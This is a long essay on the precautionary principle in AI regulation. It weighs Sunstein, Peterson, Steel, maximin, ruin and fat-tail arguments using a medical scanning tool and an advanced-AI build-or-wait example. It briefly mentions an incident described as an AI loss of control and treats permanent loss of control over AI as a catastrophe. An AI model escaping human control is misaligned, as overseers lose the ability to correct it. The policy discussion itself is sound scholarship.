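Regulators have met real examples of the second step. Governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, because they were destroying the ozone layer. Manufacturers replaced them with two other groups of chemicals, one with about a tenth of the effect on ozone and the other with none. The substitutes trap heat in the atmosphere, and some turned out to be toxic to laboratory animals. They could also cost several times as much as CFCs, which slowed the spread of refrigeration and safer food in poorer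 countries. Few people now think the phase-out was a mistake, but a rule that forbade every possible risk to health or the environment would have forbidden both the CFCs and the phase-out.

Sunstein offers a psychological explanation for why people find the strong principle helpful even if it forbids everything. They apply it to the risks they notice and overlook the rest, so it seems to favour one course of action. Vivid or recent disasters come to mind more easily than ordinary dangers. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching programme on behavioural ethics at the University of Texas, describes two more of the causes Sunstein identifies. One is the belief that nature is benevolent, which makes new technology look more dangerous than what it replaces, although natural things such as tobacco can also kill. The other is loss aversion, the tendency to dislike losses more than one enjoys gains of the same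 size. A patient's death therefore seems like a loss if the scanning tool wrongly cleared her, but only a missed gain if nobody found her tumour, even though the outcome is the same.

This explains why people might misuse the principle, but it doesn't show that any particular precaution is mistaken. Biases also work against precaution. Ethics Unwrapped points out that opponents of regulation tend to give more weight to what they can observe now, such as the profits from an AI product, than to distant or hypothetical harm. Excessive fear of new technology doesn't explain why officials ignored early warnings about asbestos. Finding out whether a precaution is biased requires listing the risks on each side and checking which ones the regulator left out.

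### Peterson's formal argument

Martin Peterson, a philosopher who works on decision theory, tried to prove in 2006 that the precautionary principle conflicts with rational choice. He restated it as a rule that if one option is more likely than another to end in a fatal outcome, and the fatal outcomes are equally bad, people should prefer the less dangerous option. He then set out conditions that he thought any reasonable way of choosing must meet. First, people should be able to rank all their options. Second, they should not prefer an option whose results are worse in every possible situation. The third condition, which he named after Archimedes, is that if an option becomes less attractive in its non-fatal outcomes, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.

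Two settings of the scanning tool illustrate the conflict. At the first setting, the tool flags many harmless spots, and thousands of patients have needless and painful biopsies. At the second, most of these patients avoid a biopsy, but the tool is slightly more likely to miss a fatal tumour. According to the trade-off condition, some small difference in the risk of death would exactly balance the needless biopsies, making the two settings equally good. According to the precautionary rule, the first setting is better however small that difference is. These verdicts contradict each other, so nobody can consistently accept both the rule and the condition.

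According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall objected that Peterson assumes people can list and rank all possible outcomes and estimate at least their relative likelihood. These conditions are ideal for ordinary risk management, but the precautionary principle exists for situations that lack them. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* disputes three of Peterson's premises, arguing that his treatment of uncertainty is not general enough, that his formulation of the principle is open to challenge, and that the trade-off condition fails if some values are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common scale. If nobody can measure a painful biopsy and a death on the same scale, there may be no point at which one exactly balances the other.

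Incommensurability weakens the proof, but it doesn't rescue the rule that Peterson attacked. Someone who follows that rule must refuse even a tiny increase in the chance of a death for any other kind of benefit, however large, so she could not drive to a concert. Few people who favour precaution believe this, and neither the Rio version nor the Commission's requires it, since both allow people to consider costs. Peterson's proof counts against the refusal to make trade-offs, which is also what makes the demand for proof of safety so extreme.

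### Limiting what triggers the principle

Defenders of the principle have mostly answered Sunstein by narrowing the first step of his argument. Randall thinks Sunstein assumes that any risk triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal. However, most versions require a serious threat. Case studies of ignored early warnings also suggest that these risks are often far from equal, as they were with asbestos. This reply works if only one side of a decision involves serious harm, so it doesn't help with the scanning tool, where people may die whichever way the regulator decides.

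Another reply adds a minimum standard of evidence, so that far-fetched dangers do not count. EU judges took a similar approach in the 2002 Pfizer case, which ruled out precautions against purely hypothetical risks. The philosopher Daniel Steel considers such a standard insufficient because, as he explains in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the contradiction returns whenever the harm done by the precaution also meets the standard. The deaths from banning the scanning tool would meet any standard that the hidden fault could meet, because the evidence for them is stronger.

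Per Sandin, a Swedish philosopher, suggested that people apply the principle in a context where only one kind of danger is at issue. For example, surgeons give patients antibiotics before an operation as a precaution against infection. In that context, nobody is asking whether overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria, so applying the principle leads to only one recommendation. Steel replies that there is no good reason to ignore resistant bacteria when deciding how surgeons should use antibiotics. Sunstein's complaint was about this kind of context, which leaves out some of the risks.

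Sandin and his co-authors also compared the problem to one that affects every decision rule. A rule may give one answer for a single patient and another for all similar patients. If that were the only problem, the precautionary principle would be no worse than other decision rules. But Steel notes that the principle can contradict itself within a single description of the decision. For example, a hospital writing a policy on antibiotics for all its patients could find that the strong principle both requires and forbids antibiotics.

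Sandin later offered a version without formal conditions: perform those actions, and only those, that a cautious person would perform in the circumstances. A cautious person would not choose a precaution that does more harm than good, so this version neither paralyses people nor leads to extremes. However, like the advice to do what a wise person would do, it does not resolve disagreements. Two regulators who disagree about the scanning tool will also disagree about what a cautious regulator would do.

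Some philosophers appeal to the common view that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, which would make deaths caused by the tool count for more than deaths from a ban. Steel answers that a government acts when it imposes a regulation, so it also causes the harm the regulation does. Whether or not people killed by a faulty tool have a stronger complaint than people who die without it, a rule that forbids both kinds of harm still contradicts itself.

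### Steel's consistency test

Steel thinks that proportionality, the idea that a precaution should be as strong as the threat warrants, solves the problem, but that earlier accounts left it too vague. He defines it by two requirements, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that, among precautions that pass this test, less costly ones should be preferred. He lets the damage condition, the knowledge condition and the remedy vary from case to case, but once they are fixed, they apply to the precaution as well as to the technology.

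The scanning tool shows how the test works. Suppose the regulator begins with the rule that any activity that might kill people should be banned. Banning the tool might also kill people, so the rule prohibits the very ban it was supposed to justify. The rule fails the consistency test, and the regulator has to drop it. Suppose the regulator then adopts the rule that if some scientific evidence shows that an activity will cause many deaths, people should restrict it in a way that prevents them. The trials left out some makes of scanner, and earlier tools of the same kind failed on unfamiliar images, so there is some evidence of danger. The regulator proposes that a radiologist reread the scans that the tool clears. Rereading takes staff time, but there is no evidence that it would cause many deaths, so the rule supports rereading without also counting against it. If rereading only the scans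 from untested machines would protect patients equally well, the regulator should choose that on grounds of efficiency, because it takes less staff time.

Steel also applies the test to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which its supporters could have described as a precaution. Wars cause enormous harm, so a version of the principle that supports the invasion may also oppose it. If every such version does, the principle cannot justify the invasion.

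His account answers the charge of contradiction, because a rule that passes the consistency test cannot both require and forbid the same precaution. It also shifts the principle's support toward modest safeguards, which tend to pass, and away from drastic measures, which tend to fail because they do serious harm of their own. A ban is most likely to pass when people can easily do without the technology.

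The result of the consistency test depends on which damage and knowledge conditions are chosen. If the damage condition is "many deaths" and the knowledge condition is "scientifically plausible", a moratorium on superintelligence may fail, since Amodei thinks AI could soon cure most major diseases and patients would die during the wait. If the damage condition is instead "human extinction", the moratorium passes unless waiting could plausibly lead to extinction too. Both versions are consistent in their own terms, so choosing between them requires a reason, beyond consistency, to treat extinction as a special kind of loss.

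### Whether the weak versions are trivial

Sunstein accepts that the weak versions are coherent but considers them trivial. He argues that no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking a precaution, so everyone already complies with the weak versions. The political philosopher Catriona McKinnon makes the related criticism that if a weak version only permits precautions, a government could comply with it without ever taking any.

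The case studies that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites count against the first claim. In many of them, there was some evidence of harm, and opponents of regulation argued that the link was not yet proved. A rule against that argument would have made a difference. Steel bases his account on such a rule, under which people should avoid decision rules that uncertainty can paralyse. He calls it the meta-precautionary principle because it limits how people may decide instead of telling them what to decide. For example, an official who will act only after completing a cost-benefit analysis may have to wait for ever if she cannot complete one without numerical probabilities.

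The company therefore cannot oppose monitoring of the scanning tool on the grounds that nobody has found a fault. It has to argue that the monitoring would be useless or too expensive. This constrains the company, though only lightly, and McKinnon is right that it does not oblige the regulator to do anything in particular. Ethics Unwrapped similarly argues that experts disagree so strongly about the facts of AI that the principle adds little to a judgement of risks and benefits, beyond the sound advice to prepare for damage before it happens.

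Sunstein's dilemma is a fair criticism of the strongest and weakest versions of the precautionary principle, but not of the moderate ones. A demand for proof of safety does contradict itself when it is applied equally to actions and precautions. The Rio version demands little, although it forbids an argument that people have used to delay protection. The Commission's version demands more, and it avoids the contradiction by requiring officials to examine the harm from inaction and from the measure itself. Stephen Gardiner's version, which restricts maximin to narrow conditions, is also coherent, but in Steel's opinion it covers only decisions that were already easy. The advice of a coherent, moderate principle depends on comparing the dangers on each side, so nobody can cite it as a reason for holding a technology back without first making that comparison.

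### The reversal test

The regulator could also free the strong version from contradiction by applying it only to new activities. The scanning tool would then need proof of safety, while radiologists could go on working as before, however many tumours they missed. This rule always gives an answer because it exempts whatever people already do, but the regulator would have to justify that exemption.

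Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised the reversal test in 2006 to find out whether people have a reason to keep things as they are or are merely attached to the present state, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. They had in mind technologies to increase human intelligence, but the test works for anything that can go up or down. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase something, we ask her whether it would be good to reduce it. If she thinks that would be bad as well, she is claiming that the present level is the best available, or close to it. She should then explain why, and if she can't, we have reason to suspect bias.

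Suppose a regulator opposes giving software a larger role in reading medical scans. Most hospitals already use some older software that marks suspicious spots. If the regulator doesn't think patients would be better off without it, he has to explain why the present mixture of human and machine judgement happens to be right. He may have a good answer. Hospitals know the faults of the old software and have trained their staff to catch them, whereas nobody knows the faults of the new tool. Switching also takes time and money. The reversal test requires an explanation but doesn't assume that change is good.

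Bostrom and Ord added a second version, the double reversal test, for people who give such answers. If a shortage of radiologists were about to make hospitals miss more tumours, most people would approve of adopting the new tool to keep detection at its present level. When the shortage ended some years later, hospitals with both the tool and a full staff would find more tumours than ever. Should they then remove the tool to bring detection back down? If that seems absurd, the old level was not the best one, and the cost of changing over was not a decisive objection.

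The test also applies to people who oppose restraint. Someone who thinks slowing AI development would be harmful, but doesn't want governments to speed it up either, has to explain why the pace set by commercial competition is the right one. She may argue that markets usually judge such things better than governments do, but that claim needs evidence, just as the regulator's does.

### Rival defaults

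Critics of precaution have proposed principles of their own, including the innovation principle, which the European Regulation and Innovation Forum, a group of industrial companies, began to promote in 2013. The group proposed that EU institutions fully assess and address the impact on innovation whenever they consider a policy or regulation. The European Commission adopted a version of the principle for drafting its laws, though the EU has no agreed definition of it. Some of its critics see it as a lobbyists' device for neutralising precaution. The word "address" is ambiguous. It could mean only that officials must take the impact into account, or it could mean that they must prevent every harm to innovation, in which case hardly any regulation could pass.

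Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, defends a stronger default that he calls permissionless innovation. He argues that people should generally be free to experiment with new technologies and business models. Unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm, society should let it continue and deal with problems later. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* records the similar objection that California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, would inevitably discourage innovation and make the state too risky for AI businesses.

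Thierer's default also has Manson's three parts: a damage condition (serious harm), a knowledge condition (a compelling case), and a remedy (restriction). It differs from the Wingspread version mainly in how much evidence a restriction requires and who has to supply it. Its weak point is the promise to deal with problems later, which nobody can keep if the harm leaves no one able to respond. The promise is more reasonable for something like a faulty scanning tool, which hospitals can switch off after learning from its failure.

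A very strong innovation principle would also face a version of Sunstein's problem. Suppose the rule is that speculative harm must never hold back a beneficial innovation. If farmers may put every new antibiotic in animal feed, bacteria may become resistant and the next generation of antibiotics may fail. Permitting one innovation would then hold back another, so someone who wants as much innovation as possible sometimes has reason to restrict particular innovations.

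Max More, a philosopher and a founder of modern transhumanism (the movement to extend human abilities through technology), wrote his proactionary principle in 2004 in reply to the precautionary principle. He starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate. He argues that anyone who proposes a restriction should judge the risks by the available science and not by popular fears, count the opportunities lost as well as the burdens of the restriction itself, and choose measures in proportion to the probability and size of the effects. He also argues that people should treat natural and technological risks on the same basis and deal with known threats before hypothetical ones.

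Much of this overlaps with the Commission's tests, since both require proportionality and a comparison of action with inaction. They differ on hypothetical threats, which More ranks last and which the Commission's version exists to cover. For the scanning tool, More would begin with the tumours that doctors are missing now. This is reasonable when the known threat is larger, but a fixed order of priority would be a mistake if the hypothetical threat were a thousand times worse.

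### When precaution and innovation agree

The weak versions of the precautionary and innovation principles do not conflict. Under the first, people may not use uncertainty as an excuse for postponing protection. Under the second, they should take into account the innovation that a restriction would prevent. A simple calculation shows how a regulator who follows both might lean towards precaution on one question and towards innovation on another.

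Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, *M* the cost of a missed hazard, and *p* the probability, before any further tests, that the scanning tool has a hidden fault. Suppose a new test then gives some result. Let *L* be how many times likelier that result is if the tool is faulty than if it is sound. If *L* is 5, the result counts fairly strongly against the tool, and if *L* is 1, it tells the regulator nothing. A restriction has the higher expected value when

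*L* > (*F*/*M*) × (1 − *p*)/*p*.

Suppose that *p* is one in five, so the last part of the formula is 4. Banning a sound tool would lose 300 lives a year, and banning a faulty one would save 100. *F*/*M* is therefore 3, and the regulator should ban the tool only if *L* is greater than 12, which requires strong evidence of a fault. If the regulator instead requires rereading of the scans, it might lose two lives a year with a sound tool, because radiologists would have less time for other patients, and it would prevent the 100 extra deaths with a faulty one. *F*/*M* is then 0.02, and the regulator should require rereading whenever *L* is greater than 0.08. This means requiring it unless a test gives a result at least 12.5 times as likely with a sound tool as with a faulty one.

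Before any new test, then, the regulator should require rereading but not ban the tool. The same formula leads it to act on slight evidence in the first case, as supporters of precaution recommend, and to refuse to do so in the second, as supporters of innovation recommend. Nobody can say whether precaution justifies restricting the tool without specifying the restriction, because the harm from a wrong decision differs for each one.

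The agreement breaks down if one side refuses all trade-offs. Someone who thinks no benefit could justify a single death caused by a machine in effect makes *M* infinite and will restrict the tool whatever the evidence, while someone who treats the freedom to innovate as sacred makes *F* infinite and will never restrict it. The formula also needs a value for *p* and some idea of the harms, which regulators can estimate for a tool that reads chest scans. They can't easily do so for a general-purpose AI model, because millions of people will use it in ways nobody has listed.

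A regulatory sandbox puts both weak principles into practice. It lets a company test a product under supervision for a limited time with a limited number of users. The limits keep the harm from a missed hazard small while the regulator learns what the harms are. The British medicines regulator runs a sandbox for AI medical devices, called AI Airlock, which would suit the scanning tool well.

### A protective law postponed

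Ethics Unwrapped describes the EU's AI Act as an official application of the precautionary principle, but the innovation principle also guided its drafting. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep records and ensure that people can oversee the systems, among other duties. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to a July 2026 report in The National Law Review, an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The same law added new bans from December 2026, including one on AI-generated intimate imagery.

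Here lawmakers delayed a safeguard rather than a technology. The main argument for the delay was that companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed to comply. The Rio version of the principle concerns uncertainty about the harm, and this was uncertainty about how to implement the protection, so the EU did not clearly violate it. A company that had to guess what the law required might also have kept a useful product off the market.

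Even so, the people whom the duties would have protected must wait up to sixteen months longer. Patients have some protection meanwhile, because a tool that reads scans must still satisfy the EU's rules on medical devices, but a system that sorts job applications needs no equivalent approval. Under the Commission's own 2000 guidelines, officials who decide not to act should examine the consequences of inaction. For the postponement, they should therefore estimate how many people faulty systems will harm before the new dates, and compare that number with the benefits that would have been lost if companies had faced the duties without the standards.

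## Guarding against the worst outcome

People may be able to say which outcome would be worst even when they cannot estimate how likely the dangers on each side are. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, requires only a ranking of the outcomes, not their probabilities. It therefore seems well suited to deep uncertainty, and several philosophers have used it to turn the precautionary principle into an exact rule.

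Suppose a government must decide whether to let a company build a very powerful AI system now or make it wait ten years for safety research. The government assumes the research would make the system safe. Each outcome has an invented number that represents how good or bad it would be.

| | People could control the system today | People could not control the system today | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
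| **Build now** | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| **Wait ten years** | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Maximin depends only on the right-hand column, and it favours waiting because 80 is better than −1,000. It would still favour waiting if the chance of losing control were one in a billion, or if building now could bring benefits worth a million instead of 100.

### Harsanyi's objection

The philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it. He argued that they would use maximin, and so choose the society whose worst-off members do best. In reply, the economist John Harsanyi argued that maximin was absurd.

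Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, imagines a New Yorker who is offered two jobs: a tedious, badly paid one in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that she can take only if she flies there at once. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job, while the worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash. Under maximin, she should stay, however safe the flight is and however much she wants the better job. Anyone who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

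Harsanyi argued that maximin violates a requirement of continuity. As the chance of a crash shrinks, its influence on the decision should shrink too, but under maximin even the smallest chance determines the choice until it reaches exactly zero. He accepted that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable choices, but argued that this happens only when they are about as good as the choices based on expected utility, which is expected value with each outcome measured by how strongly the person prefers it.

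The same flaw makes maximin a poor guide to making technology safer. If testing and monitoring cut the chance of losing control from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the worst outcome is still −1,000, so the technology scores no better under maximin. Amodei's evaluators and waiting periods would have no value under this rule unless they removed the danger completely.

### Gardiner's conditions

Rawls did not recommend maximin for everyday decisions. He called it a rule of thumb for special circumstances, which the philosopher Stephen Gardiner made the basis of his core precautionary principle in 2006. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, sets out the three conditions:

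- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- The people choosing care little for what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have outcomes that people can hardly accept.

Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic, so that people don't take precautions against every disaster they can imagine. In his example, someone who chooses option A will either receive $100 or be shot, while option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. She has no idea how likely any of these outcomes is. Choosing B seems sensible, because another $50 is not worth an unknown chance of being shot. But Harsanyi's New Yorker knows that planes rarely crash, and she cares a great deal about the better job, so Gardiner's principle gives her no reason to stay at home.

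Gardiner thought that his principle matched people's intuitions about the standard cases for precaution, including climate change. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes this and argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation match those intuitions better. Sunstein objects that the principle risks being trivial. People should clearly pay a dollar to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe, but policy disputes arise because precautions cost much more than that.

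### Whether advanced AI meets the conditions

The condition that probabilities are unknown holds at least in part. Sunstein thinks nobody has a basis for saying whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent. Some economists, including Milton Friedman, denied that such cases exist, arguing that people's choices reveal the probabilities they have in mind. Sunstein replies that one could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strange noises, but this doesn't mean the dogs have good grounds for them.

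Even so, a government may know enough to decide without maximin. Let *p* be the chance that people could not control the system if the company built it today. Waiting has the higher expected value when

80 > 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, that is, when *p* is above about 1.8 per cent.

A government that is confident the chance lies between 5 and 50 per cent should wait, and it doesn't have to settle on an exact figure. If it is confident the chance is below 1 per cent, it should let the company build. Sunstein recommends this kind of breakeven analysis when people can put limits on what they don't know. The government needs another rule only if its range includes the breakeven point.

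The condition that people care little about gains may not hold when the delayed benefits are large. If Amodei is right about the diseases that AI could soon cure, most people will care about getting those cures sooner. Sunstein similarly thinks that trying to eliminate the worst outcomes of AI would sacrifice extraordinary gains in health, safety and money.

A defender can reply that waiting only postpones these gains, which is true for humanity as a whole but not for a patient who will die before the cure arrives. The guaranteed minimum also has to be acceptable, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and the patient's is an early death. The economist Jonathan Aldred offered a different reply. He interpreted the condition in terms of incommensurability, the idea that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. This may work when the gain is cheaper electricity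 and the loss is human extinction, but it is less convincing when lives are at stake on both sides, because the patient's death is the same kind of loss as each death in the disaster.

Whether the condition holds therefore depends on how long and broad the restraint is. The loss from delaying one training run by a few weeks is probably small enough that most people would accept it to avoid an unknown chance of catastrophe. Banning all advanced AI for 30 years would cause a far greater loss, and Gardiner's principle could not justify it unless the promised cures were unlikely or could be found in other ways.

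The third condition seems to hold, since hardly anyone would accept human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. But it supports waiting only if waiting has no unacceptable outcome of its own. Gardiner's requirement that the outcomes be realistic is harder to judge. The Hugging Face incident was already a loss of control in a limited sense, but extinction would take several further steps, and people disagree about how plausible each one is.

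### Sunstein's narrower defence

In an earlier article, *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls maximin generally a terrible idea for regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being. He allows some exceptions, including cases where the worst outcomes are very bad and not improbable. But ordinary cost-benefit analysis might recommend eliminating those outcomes anyway, as Harsanyi would have predicted.

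In 2024 Sunstein defended the rule for a narrower set of cases. He rejects the common objection that it assumes infinite aversion to risk. That objection applies to someone who knows that a disaster is very unlikely and still bases the whole decision on it, but someone facing deep uncertainty doesn't know whether it is unlikely. He concedes that such uncertainty is rare in regulation. If officials know that the chance of a terrible outcome is between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent, the objection applies.

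When the probabilities really are unknown, Sunstein says regulators should ask how much worse the worst outcome is than the other bad ones, and how much they would lose by avoiding it. Suppose that allowing a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cause a net loss of $10 million, compared with banning it. Maximin requires the ban, but a country that can easily afford to lose $10 million has no good reason to follow that rule. The rule is more attractive if the worst outcome is a catastrophe and the safer option gives up little.

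He also points out that a society may face many such hazards. If it spent heavily to remove one potential catastrophe of unknown probability, it might have nothing left to address a less severe but still terrible harm with a 90 per cent chance of happening. This is a practical objection to applying maximin to AI alone, since money and attention are also needed to guard against pandemics and nuclear weapons.

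Sunstein nevertheless concludes that strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe are reasonable when waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If people end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "so be it". That is easy to accept when the result is an unnecessary flood barrier, but much harder for a patient whose treatment a precaution delays. His own question about what people would lose should include her losses.

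### The argument from ruin

Someone can accept that a technology has large benefits and still argue that no benefit justifies risking everything. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) defines ruin as a loss from which recovery is impossible, such as a gambler losing his whole fortune or a species dying out. The paper calls for strict precaution only against harm that could spread through an entire system. It exempts small-scale nuclear power because an accident would do local damage, but includes genetically modified crops because they can breed with wild plants and spread.

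This gives them an answer to Harsanyi's example of crossing the street. A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic may die, but other people survive and may learn from her mistake. Societies have made progress through many small failures of this sort, but nobody could learn from a failure that killed everyone.

Part of their case rests on repetition. A small risk may seem worth taking once, but the same reasoning will recommend taking it again. If each attempt carries an independent 1 per cent chance of ruin, the chance of ruin somewhere in 100 attempts is

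1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or about 63 per cent.

If a company accepts a 1 per cent chance of disaster for each new AI system, a disaster becomes almost certain once it builds enough of them. The company therefore cannot defend its policy by considering the risk of one system at a time.

The figure of 63 per cent holds only if the attempts are independent, like spins of a roulette wheel. Suppose instead that a design has a 1 per cent chance of being deadly, and that a deadly design would kill everyone on its first use. Surviving the first use would then show that the design was safe, so the total risk from 100 uses would still be 1 per cent. Successive AI systems fall between these cases. They share many methods, so the safety of one is some evidence about the next, but each is more capable than the last and may be dangerous in a new way.

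The risk may also change over time. If it started at 1 per cent and developers learned enough to halve it with every new system, the total risk from an endless series would be slightly under 2 per cent. If it started at 1 per cent but grew as the systems became more powerful, the total risk from 100 of them would be higher than 63 per cent. Repeated risks therefore need not lead to ruin, but developers who keep taking them have to show that the risk from each new system is falling quickly.

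Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is infinitely bad. They measure harm by adding up the destruction over the whole time it lasts, so the harm of extinction, which lasts forever, is infinite. They consider gains necessarily finite, so even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs any gain. But some gains also last forever. The eradication of smallpox protects every later generation, so the same method would make its value infinite. And if waiting carries any chance of extinction, then waiting and proceeding both have infinite expected harm, and the method cannot show which is worse.

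"The Precautionary Principle" considers the claim that the world needs genetically modified crops to prevent famine. It compares this claim to urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty, and says that better agricultural policies would feed the hungry more safely. This is a good reply if a safer remedy exists, but it doesn't help when people need the technology to prevent another danger that could ruin everyone.

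### Fat tails

The economist Martin Weitzman found a different reason to focus on extreme outcomes, which lie in the tails of a probability distribution. Human height has thin tails, meaning that extreme heights become improbable so quickly that no one is tall enough to noticeably change a city's average. Wealth has a fat tail, so one billionaire can have more money than everyone else in town combined.

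Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that uncertainty about how the climate works fattens the tails of the distribution of possible damage. Researchers have to estimate the basic numbers in their models from limited experience, and when they allow for every value those numbers might have, extreme damage becomes more probable than any single model suggests. More data reduce the problem but do not remove it, because past experience contains so few extremes.

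This can leave cost-benefit analysis without an answer. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of losing 1 unit of wealth, and each more extreme outcome is ten times as bad as the one before. If each is 20 times less likely than the one before, it adds half as much to the expected loss, and the total comes to 0.2 units. If each is only five times less likely, it adds twice as much, and the total grows without limit. Nobody can then compare the expected loss with the cost of a precaution. Weitzman called his version of this result the dismal theorem.

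Nordhaus, another climate economist, stresses that the theorem depends on fat tails and also on an aversion to risk so strong that people approaching destitution would make any sacrifice to avoid further losses. A society with such preferences would give up almost everything it had to reduce the danger even slightly, and no real society does that. Weitzman himself later called the infinite result empirically unbelievable.

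His more modest point is still important. Even when the expected loss is finite, rare extremes may account for most of it, so a government that plans only for the most likely outcome will prepare too little. The argument also applies to AI, with which people have even less relevant experience. For AI, the expected loss depends heavily on how bad extinction would be, and better statistics cannot settle that. The best outcomes may also have a fat tail. Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst cases can also eliminate "miracles", and a full calculation would include both.

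### When waiting can also end in disaster

The government in the first example assumed that nothing terrible would happen during the ten years. Suppose it now considers a pandemic that would kill nearly everyone unless the AI system had already helped scientists develop a vaccine.

| | People could control the system today, and no pandemic comes | People could not control the system today, and no pandemic comes | People could control the system today, and a pandemic comes | Worst outcome |
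|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Build now** | 100 | −1,000 | 100 | −1,000 |
| **Wait ten years** | 80 | 80 | −1,000 | −1,000 |

The worst outcomes are equally bad, so maximin cannot rank the options. Adding a war that the technology could have prevented would change the table in the same way. Jonas's rule has the same problem.

A defender of maximin might say that a pandemic is less bad than losing control of AI because it would leave some survivors. If the government changes the pandemic's score from −1,000 to −900, maximin again favours waiting. But it would favour waiting even if the pandemic were almost certain and loss of control extremely unlikely. The choice would depend entirely on which disaster was slightly worse, when it should also depend on which was likelier.

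Expected value takes account of how likely each danger is. If the chance of losing control is 5 per cent and that of the pandemic is 1 per cent, building now is worth 45 and waiting is worth about 69. If the chances are reversed, building is worth 89 and waiting is worth 26. A rough judgement about which danger is more likely is therefore very useful to the government. Models that weigh AI risk against ordinary mortality depend on a similar comparison.

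Other rules that don't use probabilities break the tie, but not in a helpful way. Minimax regret, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, looks at how much worse each choice could turn out than the best choice in the same circumstances. Its supporters like it because it counts forgone benefits. In the table, the greatest possible regret is 1,080 from building and 1,100 from waiting, so the choice under this rule is to build. The choice would be the same even if loss of control were a thousand times more likely than the pandemic.

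The government might instead choose whichever option is less likely to end in catastrophe, and treat two options as equally acceptable if catastrophe is equally likely under both. This is close to the precautionary rule that Peterson attacked. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) proves that such a rule conflicts with the very mild requirement that a bad outcome should be as unlikely as possible when everything else is equal. The conflict remains even under deep uncertainty, and even if values have no common scale.

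Suppose two research programmes have the same chance of catastrophe, but the first is more likely to cure a disease if catastrophe is avoided. The mild requirement favours the first, while the precautionary rule permits either. A defender of the rule could use benefits to break the tie, as Stewart acknowledges. However, the smallest difference in the chance of catastrophe would still outweigh any benefit, which was Peterson's original complaint.

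A less extreme rule gives bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring everything else. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) supports such rules and argues that aversion to risk justifies precaution better than aversion to unknown probabilities does. In the first example, a government that counted each percentage point of danger as three would wait if the chance of losing control were above about 0.6 per cent, instead of 1.8. The rule satisfies Harsanyi's continuity requirement, because a danger still matters less as it becomes less likely. It also recognises the value of safety measures that make a disaster less likely without ruling it out.

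### Very small probabilities

Expected value has the opposite problem to maximin's, because a large enough harm can dominate the calculation however unlikely it is. Suppose a stranger demands your wallet and says that otherwise he will use magic to torture a trillion people. You don't believe him, but you can't be certain he is lying. If you think the chance that he is telling the truth is one in a trillion trillion, he can threaten so many people that the expected harm still outweighs the loss of your wallet. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is enough reason to believe in God.

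Refusing to pay seems obviously right, but it is surprisingly hard to find a rule that supports refusing without causing problems in other cases. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of work by the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describes a person with one year to live, who can exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999 and otherwise kills them at once. A second ticket raises the prize to 100 years but lowers the probability to 0.999², and a third raises it to 1,000 years with a probability of 0.999³. Each extra ticket looks worth taking, since it multiplies the person's life by ten for a tiny added risk. But someone who took 10,000 of them would have only about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving.

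In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it sometimes recommends accepting almost certain disaster for a small chance of a large enough prize, and timid if it sometimes recommends refusing a small risk however large the prize. They argue that every theory is one or the other. Timidity avoids the mugging, but they argue that it tends to require implausibly extreme aversion to risk. It can also make the best choice depend on events in distant parts of the universe that nobody can affect.

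In practice, people often ignore risks below some level. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that writers on precaution have given several names to the requirement that a risk be more than negligible, including Gardiner's "realistic outcomes" and a de minimis requirement, after the legal principle that courts should disregard trifles. A regulator might, for example, disregard any danger with a probability below one in a million. Such a threshold is in some tension with the condition that nobody can assign probabilities. But a person can know that a danger is not negligible without knowing how large it is, just as she can tell that a suitcase is too heavy for her without weighing it.

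The threshold should apply to a whole programme, not to each of its parts. Suppose a company divides a project into 1,000 steps, each with a one in two million chance of causing a catastrophe. A regulator that examined each step separately would approve them all, even though the project as a whole carries a risk of about one in 2,000, which is 500 times the threshold.

Some AI scenarios may be too far-fetched to deserve attention, but the general fear of losing control of AI is not a case of Pascal's mugging for those who take it most seriously. The researcher who left Anthropic over the danger put its probability above 10 per cent, and people wear seat belts against far smaller risks. Critics may think his estimate is much too high, but to dismiss the danger as negligible, they would need good reason to believe the true probability is many thousands of times lower.

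## Waiting in order to learn

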